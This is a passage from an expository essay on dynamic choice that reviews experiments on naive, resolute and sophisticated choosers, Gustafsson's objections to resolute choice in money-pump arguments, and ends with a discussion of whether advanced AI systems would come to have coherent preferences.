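A resolute agent avoids paying for A− only if it can keep to its plan when the last offer comes. McClennen claimed that resolute choice is feasible, and Rabinowicz thought that people differ in how much of the necessary self-control they have. Economists have tested how people behave when a plan conflicts with a later preference, but mostly with gambles rather than cyclic preferences. Clear cycles are hard to find in the laboratory, whereas many people violate expected utility theory when they choose between gambles, and these violations can produce the same conflict.

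Suppose someone prefers £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefers a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and McClennen's lottery example relied on it. Someone with these preferences can plan to take a gamble and then want the certain sum once it is available.

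### Money pumps with real losses

The experiment closest to the 1955 story used preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone chooses a likely small prize over a long shot at a bigger one, but values the long shot at £5 and the likely prize at £4. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for £5, swap it for the likely prize, and buy that for £4, leaving them £1 poorer. If the prices express real preferences, the person's preferences form a cycle, because they prefer the likely prize to the long shot, the long shot to £4.50, and £4.50 to the likely prize.

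Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people with preference reversals through real money pumps to see how soon they would stop. The reversals became less common. But someone who stops trading may have changed one of their prices, so that their preferences no longer form a cycle, or may have kept the same preferences and learned to anticipate the next offer. People in a money pump also lose money on a reversal immediately, which seldom happens in ordinary markets, so they may keep reversing elsewhere.

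### Choosing before and after a risk

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles about choosing over time by giving different groups different decision trees and paying real money. Only timing independence failed. This principle requires people to make the same choice whether they commit to it before a chance event or make it afterwards, and it is close to McClennen's coincidence condition. Resolute agents would satisfy it, so the result counts against the idea that everyone is resolute.

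Paradiso and Hey (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, asked whether people also value the two kinds of problem differently. They gave 40 students at the University of York three problems, each in three forms. In the sequential form, the students chose after a chance event. In the planned form, they committed to that choice beforehand, and in the static form they chose between two gambles. The students bid to play each of the nine versions by pressing a key when a rising price reached their limit. One version was then drawn at random, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and played it. Everyone received £5 for taking part.

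| Gambles available | Mean bid, sequential | Mean bid, planned | Mean bid, static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of £4, or 24% chance of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| 60% chance of £4, or 48% chance of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
| 30% chance of £4, or 6% chance of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

The students bid much less for the planned form, and none of the standard ways of choosing explains why. Naive and resolute agents should value the planned and sequential forms equally, since both expect to carry out their plans. A sophisticated agent should value the planned form at least as much as the sequential one, because it prevents a later change of mind. Paradiso and Hey suggest that people may not know what they will want later, or may prefer to put decisions off. Strotz had made a similar point about why people avoid binding themselves. The bids are a rough measure, however, since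 students offered £7.77 for a problem whose best option was a 6% chance of £40, which pays £2.40 on average.

### Using bids to identify plans

Hey recognised in *Do People (Want to) Plan?* that plans are hard to observe. People have no incentive to report their plans honestly, and asking about a plan may prompt them to make one. If the experimenter forces them to carry out the plan they report, they are making a binding commitment and no longer choosing in sequence.

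Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, a study that appeared in a journal in 2009, avoided asking about plans by collecting both bids and choices. In one of their trees, the subject could take a fixed gamble with a 25% chance of £31 and otherwise £1. Or they could enter a lottery that gave them a 25% chance to choose between a certain £30 and an 80% chance of £50. Consider someone with the common ratio preferences above, who ranks the fixed gamble below a 20% chance of £50 but above a 25% chance of £30:

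| Way of choosing | First move | Later choice, if reached | Bids what they think this is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | enters the lottery | takes the £30 | a 20% chance of £50 |
| Resolute | enters the lottery | tries for the £50 | a 20% chance of £50 |
| Sophisticated | takes the fixed gamble | none | the fixed gamble |

The bid identifies sophisticated subjects, and the later choice distinguishes naive subjects from resolute ones. In another tree, subjects chose among the same three gambles all at once, so all three types should bid what a 20% chance of £50 is worth to them. Sophisticated subjects should therefore bid less when the choice comes in stages, while naive and resolute subjects should bid the same for both trees.

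Fifty students at York bid for twelve decision trees, in three sets of four, and then played them all. They had 15 minutes for each set and could practise as often as they liked in that time. Each received £20. In each group of five, the highest bidder for one randomly drawn tree paid the second-highest bid and kept the outcome of that tree, so a student had on average only a 1 in 60 chance of keeping the outcome of any particular tree. Hey and Lotito secretly fixed the chance events in the real round so that students would reach the later choices, and admitted that this was a deception.

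People give different answers to the same question roughly a quarter to a third of the time, so a student's choices in a few trees could not reliably identify their type. Hey and Lotito therefore used all 24 responses from each student, twelve bids and twelve sets of choices. They assumed that students weighted outcomes by distorted probabilities, and they estimated which type made each student's responses most likely, allowing for random error. Naive choice fit best for 25 students, resolute choice for 20 and sophisticated choice for 5. Among the 28 students whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility theory, 15 were best described as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated.

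Some of these labels are uncertain. One student, for example, was 63% likely to be naive, 31% likely to be sophisticated and 6% likely to be resolute, assuming the three types were equally likely to begin with. The small number of sophisticated students is still notable, because economists often assume that people with changing preferences choose this way. Hey and Lotito had expected resolute choice to be difficult and were surprised to find so much of it. They suggested that students had used the long practice periods to work out a strategy.

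### Dividing money in two stages

In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) replaced bids with a simpler task and added myopic choice. A subject divided €40 between Left and Right, knowing the chance of each. A random draw then picked one side, and the subject lost the money on the other. They divided the remaining money between two further branches, and their payoff was the amount on the branch picked by a second draw. Seventy-one subjects in Rome did this for 27 problems with different chances, and each was paid for one problem chosen at random.

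For someone who distorts probabilities, the best division depends on when they consider it. If Left has a 60% chance and its better branch then has an 80% chance, that branch has a 48% chance from the start. Distorting 48% and distorting 80% can lead to different divisions. Hey and Panaccione calculated what a moderately risk-averse person with one such distortion would do in this problem, where the better branch on the right had a 60% chance:

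| Way of choosing | Puts on Left | Then puts on Left's better branch | Share of the remaining money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 | 69% |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 | 69% |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 | 69% |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 | 81% |

Only the resolute person divides the remaining money as they would have planned at the start. The other three make the same division at the second stage, but each puts a different amount on Left. The myopic person splits the €40 evenly because they treat the first draw as if it determined the payoff.

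Hey and Panaccione found that resolute choice fitted 39 of the 71 subjects best, sophisticated choice 16, naive choice 9 and myopic choice 7. For 35 subjects, however, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Resolute choice accounted for 61% of the remaining 36. Under a stricter 1% test, it accounted for 77% of the 22 subjects who could still be classified.

Some of the unclassified subjects may have had no conflict to resolve, because their preferences fitted expected utility theory. Someone who divides the money in proportion to the chances, an easy rule that requires no plan, also faces no conflict. Misclassification seems a smaller problem. In simulations with one typical set of preferences, the method misclassified myopic subjects as resolute 12% of the time and never misclassified naive subjects as resolute.

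Naive and myopic choice together fitted fewer than a quarter of the subjects in Rome, whereas naive choice alone had fitted half of those in York. How people choose seems to depend heavily on the task. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment in which the same people faced several versions of a problem. Their violations of dynamic consistency also depended on the size of the probabilities.

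In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues later used the two-stage task with unknown probabilities. Subjects had to judge the chances from the mix of two colours in a box of flickering squares. Fifty-eight students in Bari were paid for one of 35 problems and earned €7 on average, while another 58 played without payment. In the paid group, expected utility theory best fitted 33 subjects, resolute choice 21, myopic choice 3 and sophisticated choice 1. In the unpaid group, the numbers were 39, 14, 5 and 0, in the same order.

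This study's count of resolute subjects is unreliable. Expected utility is a special case of the model used for resolute choice, so the resolute model should fit almost as well or better before any correction for its extra parameters. For many subjects it fits far worse, and the estimates are often nearly identical from one of these subjects to the next, as if the fitting program had never moved from its starting values. For one paid subject, the log-likelihood, where higher means a better fit, was −455 for the resolute model and −233 for expected utility.

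When probabilities are unknown, people may also depart from their plans because they revise their beliefs in unexpected ways. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment that classified participants as naive, sophisticated or resolute. It rejected Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, for more than half of them.

### Is resolute choice feasible?

If resolute people let an earlier plan guide a later choice, they should violate separability. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested this with 377 people at the University of Nottingham. The choice was between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group faced it immediately. The other two groups first had to pick squares on a screen without hitting a losing one, which gave them a 25% chance of reaching the choice.

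| Before the choice | Number who reached it | Share who took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| no risk | 48 of 48 | 56% |
| one large risk | 50 of 162 | 48% |
| six smaller risks | 46 of 167 | 52% |

Resolute choice predicts that people will gamble more after surviving a risk. Viewed from the start, the survivors' options were a 25% chance of £8 and a 20% chance of £14, and people usually prefer the larger prize when both chances are low. These participants showed the same pattern in hypothetical choices, where 53% chose an 80% chance of £12 over £8 for certain, but 88% chose a 4% chance of £12 over a 5% chance of £8. If the survivors had acted on a preference like that, the share who gambled should have risen well above 56%. The groups were small enough to hide a modest rise, but not one of that size. Only four of the 144 people who made the choice mentioned the past when they explained it.

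This experiment also avoided a problem with the studies that sorted people into types, because each person made at most one choice for money. If an experimenter pays for one of many tasks at random, the whole session becomes a larger decision tree, and nobody can say how that affects behaviour without assuming a principle about choosing over time.

The results may still be compatible if people keep to plans they have already made but don't construct one after they reach a choice. In the task with €40, people had to decide how much to put on Left, which gave them a reason to think about the second stage. In York, they had 15 minutes to practise with each set of trees. In Nottingham, they made no real decision before the choice, so they had little reason to form a plan.

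Many people may not plan at all. In *Do People Plan?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling found that more than half of their participants did not appear to plan ahead in any of three treatments, even when they could commit themselves in advance. *Are People in Groups More Farsighted than Individuals?* (2005), by the same researchers, reports a related experiment in which people decided in pairs. Those who moved first failed to predict their partners' choices, even though these were easy to predict. Such failures may help to explain why so few people in the other studies were sophisticated.

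These experiments don't settle which way of choosing is rational. Hey and Panaccione thought there was no right answer, because nobody can say whether a person's earlier or later preferences are the true ones. The results do weaken the objection that people are incapable of resolute choice. But a subject whose choices fit the resolute model may have just worked out a good division at the start and used it, without ever feeling a conflicting preference at the second stage.

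The experiments also required little resolve. In the €40 example, a naive person departs from the plan by moving only €3.39 from one branch to another, moments after the first decision. Quinn's self-torturer, by contrast, has to turn down $10,000 and may face the same offer again the following week.

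## 2022 to 2026: does a resolute agent act against its own preferences?

An agent with cyclic preferences can escape the Upfront Money Pump only by passing up something it prefers. It receives three offers in order: to pay to keep A, to swap A for B, and to swap A for C. A sophisticated agent accepts the first. A resolute agent that plans to keep A refuses all three, even though it prefers C to A and could swap for C at node 3.

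The agent could also avoid paying by planning to end with C or with B. But each of these plans includes one choice against its preferences, if it judges each choice by where that choice would lead:

| Plan | Choice against preference | Preference it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| refuse all three offers and keep A | node 3: keeps A when it could have C | C ≻ A |
| refuse twice and take C | node 2: refuses B in order to get C | B ≻ C |
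| refuse once and take B | node 1: refuses A− in order to get B | A− ≻ B |

Defenders of resolute choice therefore have to explain what happens at the node where the agent's plan conflicts with its preferences. In the chapter "Against Resolute Choice" of *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson collects six explanations from the literature and rejects them all as replies to the money pump.

### Following the plan against one's preference

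On the simplest account, the agent's preferences don't change, but it follows the plan anyway. At node 3 it still prefers C to A but keeps A.

Gustafsson considers this irrational. A full description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so its preference C ≻ A already takes into account any value it places on keeping its word. The agent therefore has no further reason to choose A.

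David Gauthier suggested such a reason in 1996. His test is whether the agent does better by keeping to the plan than by never adopting it. Without a plan, the agent would have paid at node 1 and ended with A−. The plans to keep A and to take C pass, because A ≻ A− and C ≻ A−, but the plan to take B fails, because A− ≻ B. Gauthier's test therefore does not support Ahmed's self-regulating agent, which refuses to pay and then takes B.

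Gustafsson answers that the test compares A with the wrong alternative. At node 1, it makes sense to compare keeping A with paying for it and ending with A−. By node 3, the agent can no longer end with A−, and departing from the plan would give it C. The agent adopted the plan as a means to its ends, and departing from the plan now serves those ends better.

Defenders of Gauthier can reply that an agent that accepted this reasoning would never reach node 3. It would foresee taking C there, and so taking B at node 2, and it would therefore pay at node 1, so only an agent that will pass up C reaches node 3. The reply is correct, and it shows that being such an agent is an advantage. But Gustafsson can accept this and still deny that it is rational to pass up C when the time comes. Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same doubt about whether an act is rational because being disposed to do it is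 an advantage.

Andreou surveys two kinds of argument meant to close this gap. According to the first, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, and an agent who doesn't reconsider at node 3 never compares A with C. According to the second, we should judge ways of deliberating by their benefits, and it is rational to act on a beneficial one even when that means choosing against one's preferences. Not reconsidering makes sense when thinking takes a lot of time or effort, or when strong temptation impairs judgment. The first argument is less convincing in the money pump, where the agent knew from the start that it would prefer C at node 3 and has learned nothing since.

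Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, raises a dilemma for arguments that defend a way of deliberating by its benefits. Suppose someone wants to watch one TV episode and then work, but knows that after one episode they will want to watch another. A sophisticated person watches none. Someone who could ignore the later temptation would watch one episode and still get the work done. But if rationality means doing well by one's preferences at the time, this advantage gives the tempted person no reason to stop. If it means doing well by deeper desires, and these favour stopping, the desires themselves are the reason to stop, and no argument about ways of deliberating is needed. Thoma allows for a special case in which the person's desires support more than one ranking, and leaves open whether the toxin puzzle is an exception.

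### Preferences and the desires behind them

The best defence of an agent that acts against its preferences appeals to the agent's deeper desires. Thoma arrives at this idea by asking what is wrong with paying for A−, and argues that we cannot answer that question by looking at an agent's preferences between complete outcomes.

The example is a choice between three apartments with the same rent. The smallest has 40 square metres, a view of a garden and a five-minute commute. The middle one has 70 square metres, a splendid view of the skyline, a lake and woods, and an hour's commute. The largest has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a half-hour commute. Someone who prefers whichever apartment is better in two of the three respects prefers the middle one to the smallest, the largest to the middle one, and the smallest to the largest.

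Now suppose the rental agency lets this person choose among all three apartments and gives anyone who takes the smallest the option of paying a $25 fee. Paying would be absurd, but Schwartz's earlier rule for choosing from a cycle permits it, since the smallest apartment with the fee is still part of the cycle. If preferences between outcomes are the only standard, the preference for not paying is one among several, and a person with cyclic preferences must go against at least one of them whatever they choose.

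Thoma went further and claimed that no rule based only on such preferences could forbid paying the fee and still permit the largest apartment, since each of these options beats one rival and loses to two. This is a mistake, because the uncovered-choice rule does both. It forbids paying the fee because the smallest apartment without the fee covers the smallest with the fee: it beats that option and also beats the largest apartment, the only one that option beats. It permits the largest apartment because no option covers it in this way. Thoma's 2024 reply to Andreou relied on this rule.

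A weaker version of the criticism survives. The uncovered-choice rule forbids paying the fee, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with paying, because an option can fail the rule without involving any waste. On the simplified scale for the self-torturer, for example, the rule also excludes setting 19, where the person has $190,000 more than at setting 0 and has not paid for nothing.

Thoma's explanation is that people's basic desires are for simple things such as space, a pleasant view, a short commute and money, rather than for complete outcomes. Someone who pays the fee has less money and no more of anything else. Preferences between outcomes only summarise these basic desires, and when the desires conflict, several rankings of outcomes may summarise them equally well.

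Thoma turns this into a principle about whole series of choices. A series is irrational if the agent could have chosen another that would have left it with more of something it desires and everything else the same, and if its desires would have supported each step of that other series, given the options still available at the time.

In the example with scores, A is at (10, 0) and C at (9, 1), so the main aim favours A and the weak aim favours C. If the two aims do not determine how much a point on the weak aim is worth, keeping A at node 3 serves them as well as taking C. The resolute agent then acts against its preference, but not against what it basically wants. The sophisticated agent pays for A−, at (9.9, 0), which serves the main aim less well than A and the weak aim no better. Thoma's principle therefore rules out the sophisticated agent's choice and permits the resolute agent's.

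This defence depends on where the agent's threshold of 1.5 comes from. Tversky's employer ignores small gaps in test scores because the tests are unreliable. That threshold is a convenient means to the employer's aims, so the employer can drop it without acting against them. But an agent might regard the threshold as part of what it wants, so that a point on the weak aim matters more to it than a small gap on the main one. Given those aims, it should take C, and Gustafsson's objection applies again.

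Thoma also considers the view that a preference is just a disposition to choose. Some people want these dispositions to stay the same over time and across situations. They cannot escape the pump by departing from a preference at node 3 or changing it for the occasion without frustrating that wish, so they have a reason to get rid of the cycle. Thoma concludes that the money pump gives an instrumental reason against cyclic preferences only to people with this wish, and that rationality does not require anyone to have it.

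### Changing the preference or removing the choice

McClennen argued in 1990 that adopting a plan changes what the agent prefers. An agent that plans to keep A comes to prefer A to A−, B and C, so none of the offers tempts it. It already preferred A to A− and to B, so the plan reverses only its preference for C over A.

According to Gustafsson, this stops the pump but doesn't refute the argument, because if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid paying for nothing, something was wrong with the preferences it had. Gustafsson takes the same view of evidence that people do not let others pump them repeatedly, since people who change their preferences to stop their losses have learned that something was wrong with the old ones.

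However, the revised preferences still contain a cycle. In the example with scores, the plan leaves C ≻ A−, A− ≻ B and B ≻ C unchanged. These preferences do no harm while A is available, because the agent now prefers A to all three. So the agent avoids harm without making its preferences acyclic, and once the offers are over it may go back to preferring C to A. To condemn its original preferences in ordinary life as well, Gustafsson needs his assumption that there is no rational luck, so that one possible failure is enough to condemn them.

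Gustafsson's other objection is that this account alters the decision problem. An agent could refuse the first offer without any plan, or by adopting a plan that changes its preferences. If the second is possible, it is a further option at node 1, and the decision tree should include it. Suppose that adopting a plan lowers the main score by 0.7. The plans to end with A, C and B then lead to (9.3, 0), (8.3, 1) and (7.3, 2), and the agent prefers A−, at (9.9, 0), to all of them, so it pays after all. A reduction of 0.2 would not be enough, since the agent would prefer the plan to end with C, then at (8.8, 1), to A−.

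McClennen could accept this result. He argued that resolute agents do at least as well as sophisticated ones while using fewer resources, which assumes that resolve itself takes few resources. An agent that pays 0.1 because planning would cost 0.7 has made a sensible saving. Gustafsson's objection again needs the assumption about rational luck, because it condemns preferences for the harm they do when planning is costly, even though they do no harm when planning is free.

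Another account is that adopting a plan leaves the agent unable to depart from it. McClennen himself, with Scott Shapiro, objected in 1998 that planning does not work this way. Someone who has decided to refuse an offer can still accept it, even if they never do. Gustafsson adds that removing one's later options is an extra option at node 1, just as Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied.

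Defenders of resolute choice have little reason to resist these objections, because Rabinowicz defended the resolute agent by distinguishing it from a robot that can no longer depart from its instructions. A machine that could only execute a stored plan would have no choices at nodes 2 and 3. It would choose once among A, A−, B and C, and would face all the difficulties of choosing from a whole cycle.

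### Counting the plan as part of the outcome

McClennen suggested in 1997 that a resolute agent might have a second-order preference, a preference about how it acts on its other preferences. At node 3 it would still prefer C to A, but it would also prefer to be steadfast, and its preference for steadfastness would decide the choice. Gustafsson objects that if the agent cares about steadfastness, that concern belongs in its overall preferences. If steadfastness matters enough to decide the choice, the agent prefers, all things considered, to keep A.

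A defender can accept this and drop the second level. Gustafsson traces the resulting account to Machina's 1989 article and a later one by McClennen. On this account, the outcomes at node 3 are "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it". The agent prefers the first, so it never acts against a preference and never pays, though it still prefers C to A when no plan is involved.

The same method works without plans. An agent might prefer A− to B but prefer B to "A− when I could have had A". It would refuse to pay in the Upfront Money Pump, because paying leads to the outcome it likes less than B. If the description of an outcome includes the rest of the tree, the same outcome cannot appear in different trees. "A− when I could have had A" cannot occur where A was never available, so the decision problem that the money-pump argument relies on may not be possible.

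However, the method may protect too much. Suppose an agent pays to go from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, day after day. If it says that having A after holding B is a new outcome, and one worth paying for, its preferences contain no cycle. A reply to the LessWrong forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the similar point that someone who likes going in circles has a preference about the movement, not about the states along the way. Any series of choices becomes consistent if one may divide outcomes finely enough. Broome argued in 1993 that there must be limits on what people can rationally care about, or the requirements of rationality would have no force.

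Gustafsson's limit is the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. Under it, two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between having one or the other for certain. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires indifference between A− and "A− when I could have had A", and between keeping A according to a plan and simply keeping it.

According to the argument about plans, having made a plan is not in itself a reason to carry it out. The agent's reasons for adopting the plan at node 1 no longer apply by node 3. Apart from the plan, it prefers choosing C to choosing A, as it did when it made the plan.

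The argument about lost opportunities relies on sunk costs, which are losses that nothing can undo. At the last node of the 1955 pump, the agent can have B or A−. It could have kept A for free earlier, but Gustafsson sees no reason why that lost chance should count against A− now. Robert Nozick disagreed with the general view that people should ignore sunk costs.

The Upfront Money Pump is a harder case for Gustafsson, because the agent is still at the first node when it considers paying and has lost nothing yet. He argues backwards from nodes 2 and 3, where nobody can exploit the agent, so its ordinary preferences apply and it would swap A for B. The agent knows this at node 1, so it should treat the loss of A as unavoidable. If it refused to pay merely to avoid exploitation, it would get B, at (8, 2), instead of A−, at (9.9, 0), giving up 1.9 points on its main aim to deny the exploiter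 0.1. But if the agent also cares about keeping to its plan, it would not swap A for B, and Gustafsson has to rely on his claim that a plan is not a reason to act.

Lost possibilities do seem to matter in an example from Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. Once the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Machina concluded that a rational person may take account of what can no longer happen. Gustafsson attributes the mother's preference to her concern for fairness. Giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from just giving it to her, and his principle allows this distinction because it is rational to care about fairness.

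Given that answer, the principle alone does not determine which distinctions are allowed. It permits a distinction based on fairness and forbids one based on keeping to a plan only because Gustafsson thinks it rational to care about fairness but not about keeping to a plan. Someone who values steadfastness as much as fairness could accept the principle and draw the opposite conclusion about plans.

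Others reject the restriction altogether. Schick and Paul Anand let outcomes include what the agent could have chosen, and purely formal versions of decision theory place no limits on what an agent may prefer. Under James Joyce's rule, as Thoma reports it, a description of an outcome is incomplete if adding some circumstance would make the agent like the outcome more or less. By that rule, an agent that hates being exploited faces two outcomes where Gustafsson sees one. Thoma points out that most decision theorists present their subject as a theory of how to pursue one's ends, whatever they are. On that view, it is hard to deny that an agent may have steadfastness among its ends.

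If we accept steadfastness as an end, the money pump no longer tests the preferences of an agent that has this end. A defender then needs another way to distinguish an agent that values keeping its plans from one that makes up a new outcome whenever its choices look inconsistent. One sensible check is whether the agent gives up other things for steadfastness when no money pump is involved.

### Keeping to a plan when nothing is better

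Gustafsson calls the last account the Conservative Approach. The agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This helps agents whose preferences are incomplete, but not the agent in the Upfront Money Pump, because that agent does prefer to depart.

An agent has a preferential gap between A and B if it prefers neither and is not indifferent between them. Small changes to the options do not close such a gap, so the agent may prefer B to B−, which is B less a small payment, and still have no preference between A and B−. It could then refuse B, planning to keep A, but later accept an offer of B− and end up with B− when it could have had B. An agent that follows the Conservative Approach keeps A, without ever choosing against a preference.

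Gustafsson holds that taking B− would not be irrational here, though he does not say that keeping A is irrational. When the agent adopted its plan, it had no preference between ending with A and ending with B−, and it ruled out B− only because B was available and better. B is no longer available, so that reason no longer applies. The Conservative Approach can therefore block the argument against gaps only if it requires the agent to keep A, because an agent that is merely permitted to keep A may also take B−.

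A case from Broome, which Thoma discusses, makes that hard to believe. God asks Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham cannot weigh obedience to God against his son's life. He starts up the mountain, reconsiders halfway and turns back. Isaac lives but no longer trusts his father. If Abraham had stayed at home, Isaac would have lived and still trusted him. If the Conservative Approach were a requirement, Abraham would have had to go on and kill Isaac. Thoma suggests that turning back may be irrational only as part of the whole series of choices, or that a single small loss is acceptable but going up and down the mountain indefinitely would not be.

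In an Effective Altruism Forum exchange about a policy for avoiding money pumps against incomplete preferences, Gustafsson identified the policy as the Conservative Approach. He added that wanting to avoid these pumps is not enough to support the policy, since an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences. That is right, but an agent with good reasons for having incomplete preferences has a further reason to prefer the policy, because it lets the agent keep them.

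### Should lost branches matter?

If the six accounts describe requirements of rationality, they all conflict with separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. The money-pump argument assumes separability, and Gustafsson defends the assumption by showing that each of the six accounts has a flaw. His defence is only as strong as the weakest of these objections, which is probably the one against caring about plans, since it rests on a judgment about what people may care about.

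*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* treats separability as the assumption that agents have no memory. It proposes that an agent look at the whole tree, rule out the endings in which it has paid for nothing, and stick to a plan for reaching one of the others. Gustafsson has answered a similar charge by denying that memory is the issue. An agent that respects separability can remember everything and learn from it. It can distrust the next offer if the exploiter lied about the last one. But it does not treat the mere fact that it once could have had A as a reason against A−, because A− is no worse than anything it can still get.

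Another reply to the LessWrong question rejects separability, on the grounds that an agent needs to violate it to succeed in some decision problems. This is the view behind updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned where in the decision tree it was. In a standard example from Parfit, a driver who is very good at predicting whether people will pay finds someone stranded in the desert, and will take them to town only if convinced that they will pay on arrival. Paying brings the person no benefit once they are in town, so someone who respects separability will not pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

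The Upfront Money Pump has no such driver, because the exploiter makes the same offers whatever it expects the agent to do. But at node 1 the agent is in a position similar to the driver's, since what it does depends on its prediction of a later choice. If it predicts that it will take C at node 3, it also predicts that it will take B at node 2, and so it pays. If it predicts that it will keep A at node 3, it has no reason to accept B or to pay. Its later willingness to pass up C benefits it only through its own earlier prediction, just as the traveller's willingness to pay benefits the traveller only through the driver's prediction.

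A resolute agent can also do better than one that respects separability when its preferences are unobjectionable. In the endless series of ever larger offers, an agent that never stops accepting loses money. Gustafsson suggests that an agent consider different rationales for choosing, discard those it would later stop finding convincing, and follow the best of the rest. An agent that does this refuses the first offer, whereas a resolute agent could decide to stop after a million offers and keep the gains. Gustafsson objects that the number is arbitrary, so the agent would have no reason to stop when it got there.

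He sees more promise in refusing each offer with some tiny probability, which guarantees that the agent will eventually stop. But when the draw comes up "stop", the agent may want to draw again, so this method also needs some resolve. Gustafsson does not count passing up a gain as a sign of irrationality. Still, the case makes it harder to treat a need for resolve as proof that an agent's preferences are at fault.

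*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) uses "separability" for a related condition on preferences between gambles, which is the core requirement of expected utility theory. The paper rejects the argument that people who violate this condition end up badly off by their own lights when they choose over time. It holds that the argument fails both for people who value gambles partly for their own sake and for people who value them only for their possible outcomes. In the first case, a person's attitudes to gambles help define their ends, and nobody can show that their choices over time are irrational.

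The debate remains unsettled. The May 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one where a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. This definition leaves open whether the fault lies in the concerns, in the individual choices or in the way the person connects them.

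In online discussions in 2026, critics of resolute choice used Gustafsson's main objections to argue that a resolute agent either acts against its present preferences or has changed them and no longer defends the original ones. One proposed reply is that the agent's real preferences concern the whole course of events and never change, like those of an investor who always wants the highest long-run growth of wealth.

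This investor is a poor example of resolve, however, because the investor's plan and preferences never conflict when the bets are independent. If n successive bets multiply wealth by g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, the average growth rate is (log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ)/n. Past bets only add a constant to this sum, so the best overall strategy is also best at every node. For an agent with cyclic preferences, evaluating whole courses of events does not remove the cycle, because the agent's plans lead to A, B, C and A−, and its preferences between these outcomes are still cyclic.

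### Rational choice and possible design

Gustafsson's arguments concern whether a rational agent could choose resolutely. Whether anyone could build or train an agent to do so is a separate question. In the forum exchange, Gustafsson remarked that many people may be irrational, so a way of choosing isn't rational just because people choose that way. By the same reasoning, resolute choice could be irrational without being rare or difficult.

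A programmer could write a rule that makes a system refuse A− whenever it could have kept A for free. The system would follow the rule without needing a reason to care about lost opportunities, and it would not pay even if all of Gustafsson's objections were sound. Gustafsson sees no reason why separability should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others, but that is again a claim about what is rational for them. It would affect their behavior only if they examined their own rules and dropped those they could not justify. It is also disputed whether advanced AI would be under pressure to do so.

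For a designer, the six accounts are different ways to build an agent, and they lead to different behaviour outside the pump. Suppose that an agent planned to keep A and has reached node 3. In one variation, C unexpectedly comes with a large bonus. In another, the agent finishes with A, and later a stranger who has nothing to do with the plan offers to swap it for C:

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Large bonus added to C | Later offer of C from a stranger |
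|---|---|---|
| acts against its preference | depends on how strictly it follows plans | accepts |
| has revised its preference | accepts if the bonus outweighs its new preference for A | refuses, unless the old preference has returned |
| cannot deviate | refuses | accepts |
| cares about keeping to the plan | accepts if the bonus outweighs steadfastness | accepts |

The table leaves out the Conservative Approach because an agent following it would not have refused the ordinary offer of C. Agents with the other designs all refuse the three offers in the original pump, so training that rewarded only those refusals would not determine which design it produced. An agent with a lasting change of preference would keep refusing C long after the exploiter had left.

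## 2023 to 2026: would advanced AI need coherent preferences, or only a policy?

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, while AI safety researchers have used them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. These questions are different because a system might keep preferences that a philosopher would call irrational if nobody exploits them, and might lose reasonable ones if training penalized them.

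### The argument from exploitation

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave an early version of the prediction that advanced AI would have coherent preferences. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Markets and natural selection remove such faults only where a competitor already exploits them. Omohundro argued that an AI system that can rewrite itself would also look for faults that nobody has exploited yet, and would remove them unless doing so took too many resources. In the limit, it would maximize expected utility.

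Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange and got back fewer when she traded two oranges away. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that never wastes anything in this way must act as if it had a consistent rate of exchange between the things it wants.

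The agent in the example with scores has no such rate. It twice trades one point on its main aim for one on its weak aim, then trades both weak-aim points back for two on the main aim. It would give up almost 0.5 points to make each of these three trades, so it could lose almost 1.5 points in a full round.

Yudkowsky adds that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he argues that a powerful AI system will look consistent to humans if they cannot see it wasting anything, even if it goes in circles somewhere too complicated for them to notice. Losses from inconsistent choices, training and a system's own reflection might all push it towards preferences that fit expected utility theory. All three can be called coherence pressure.

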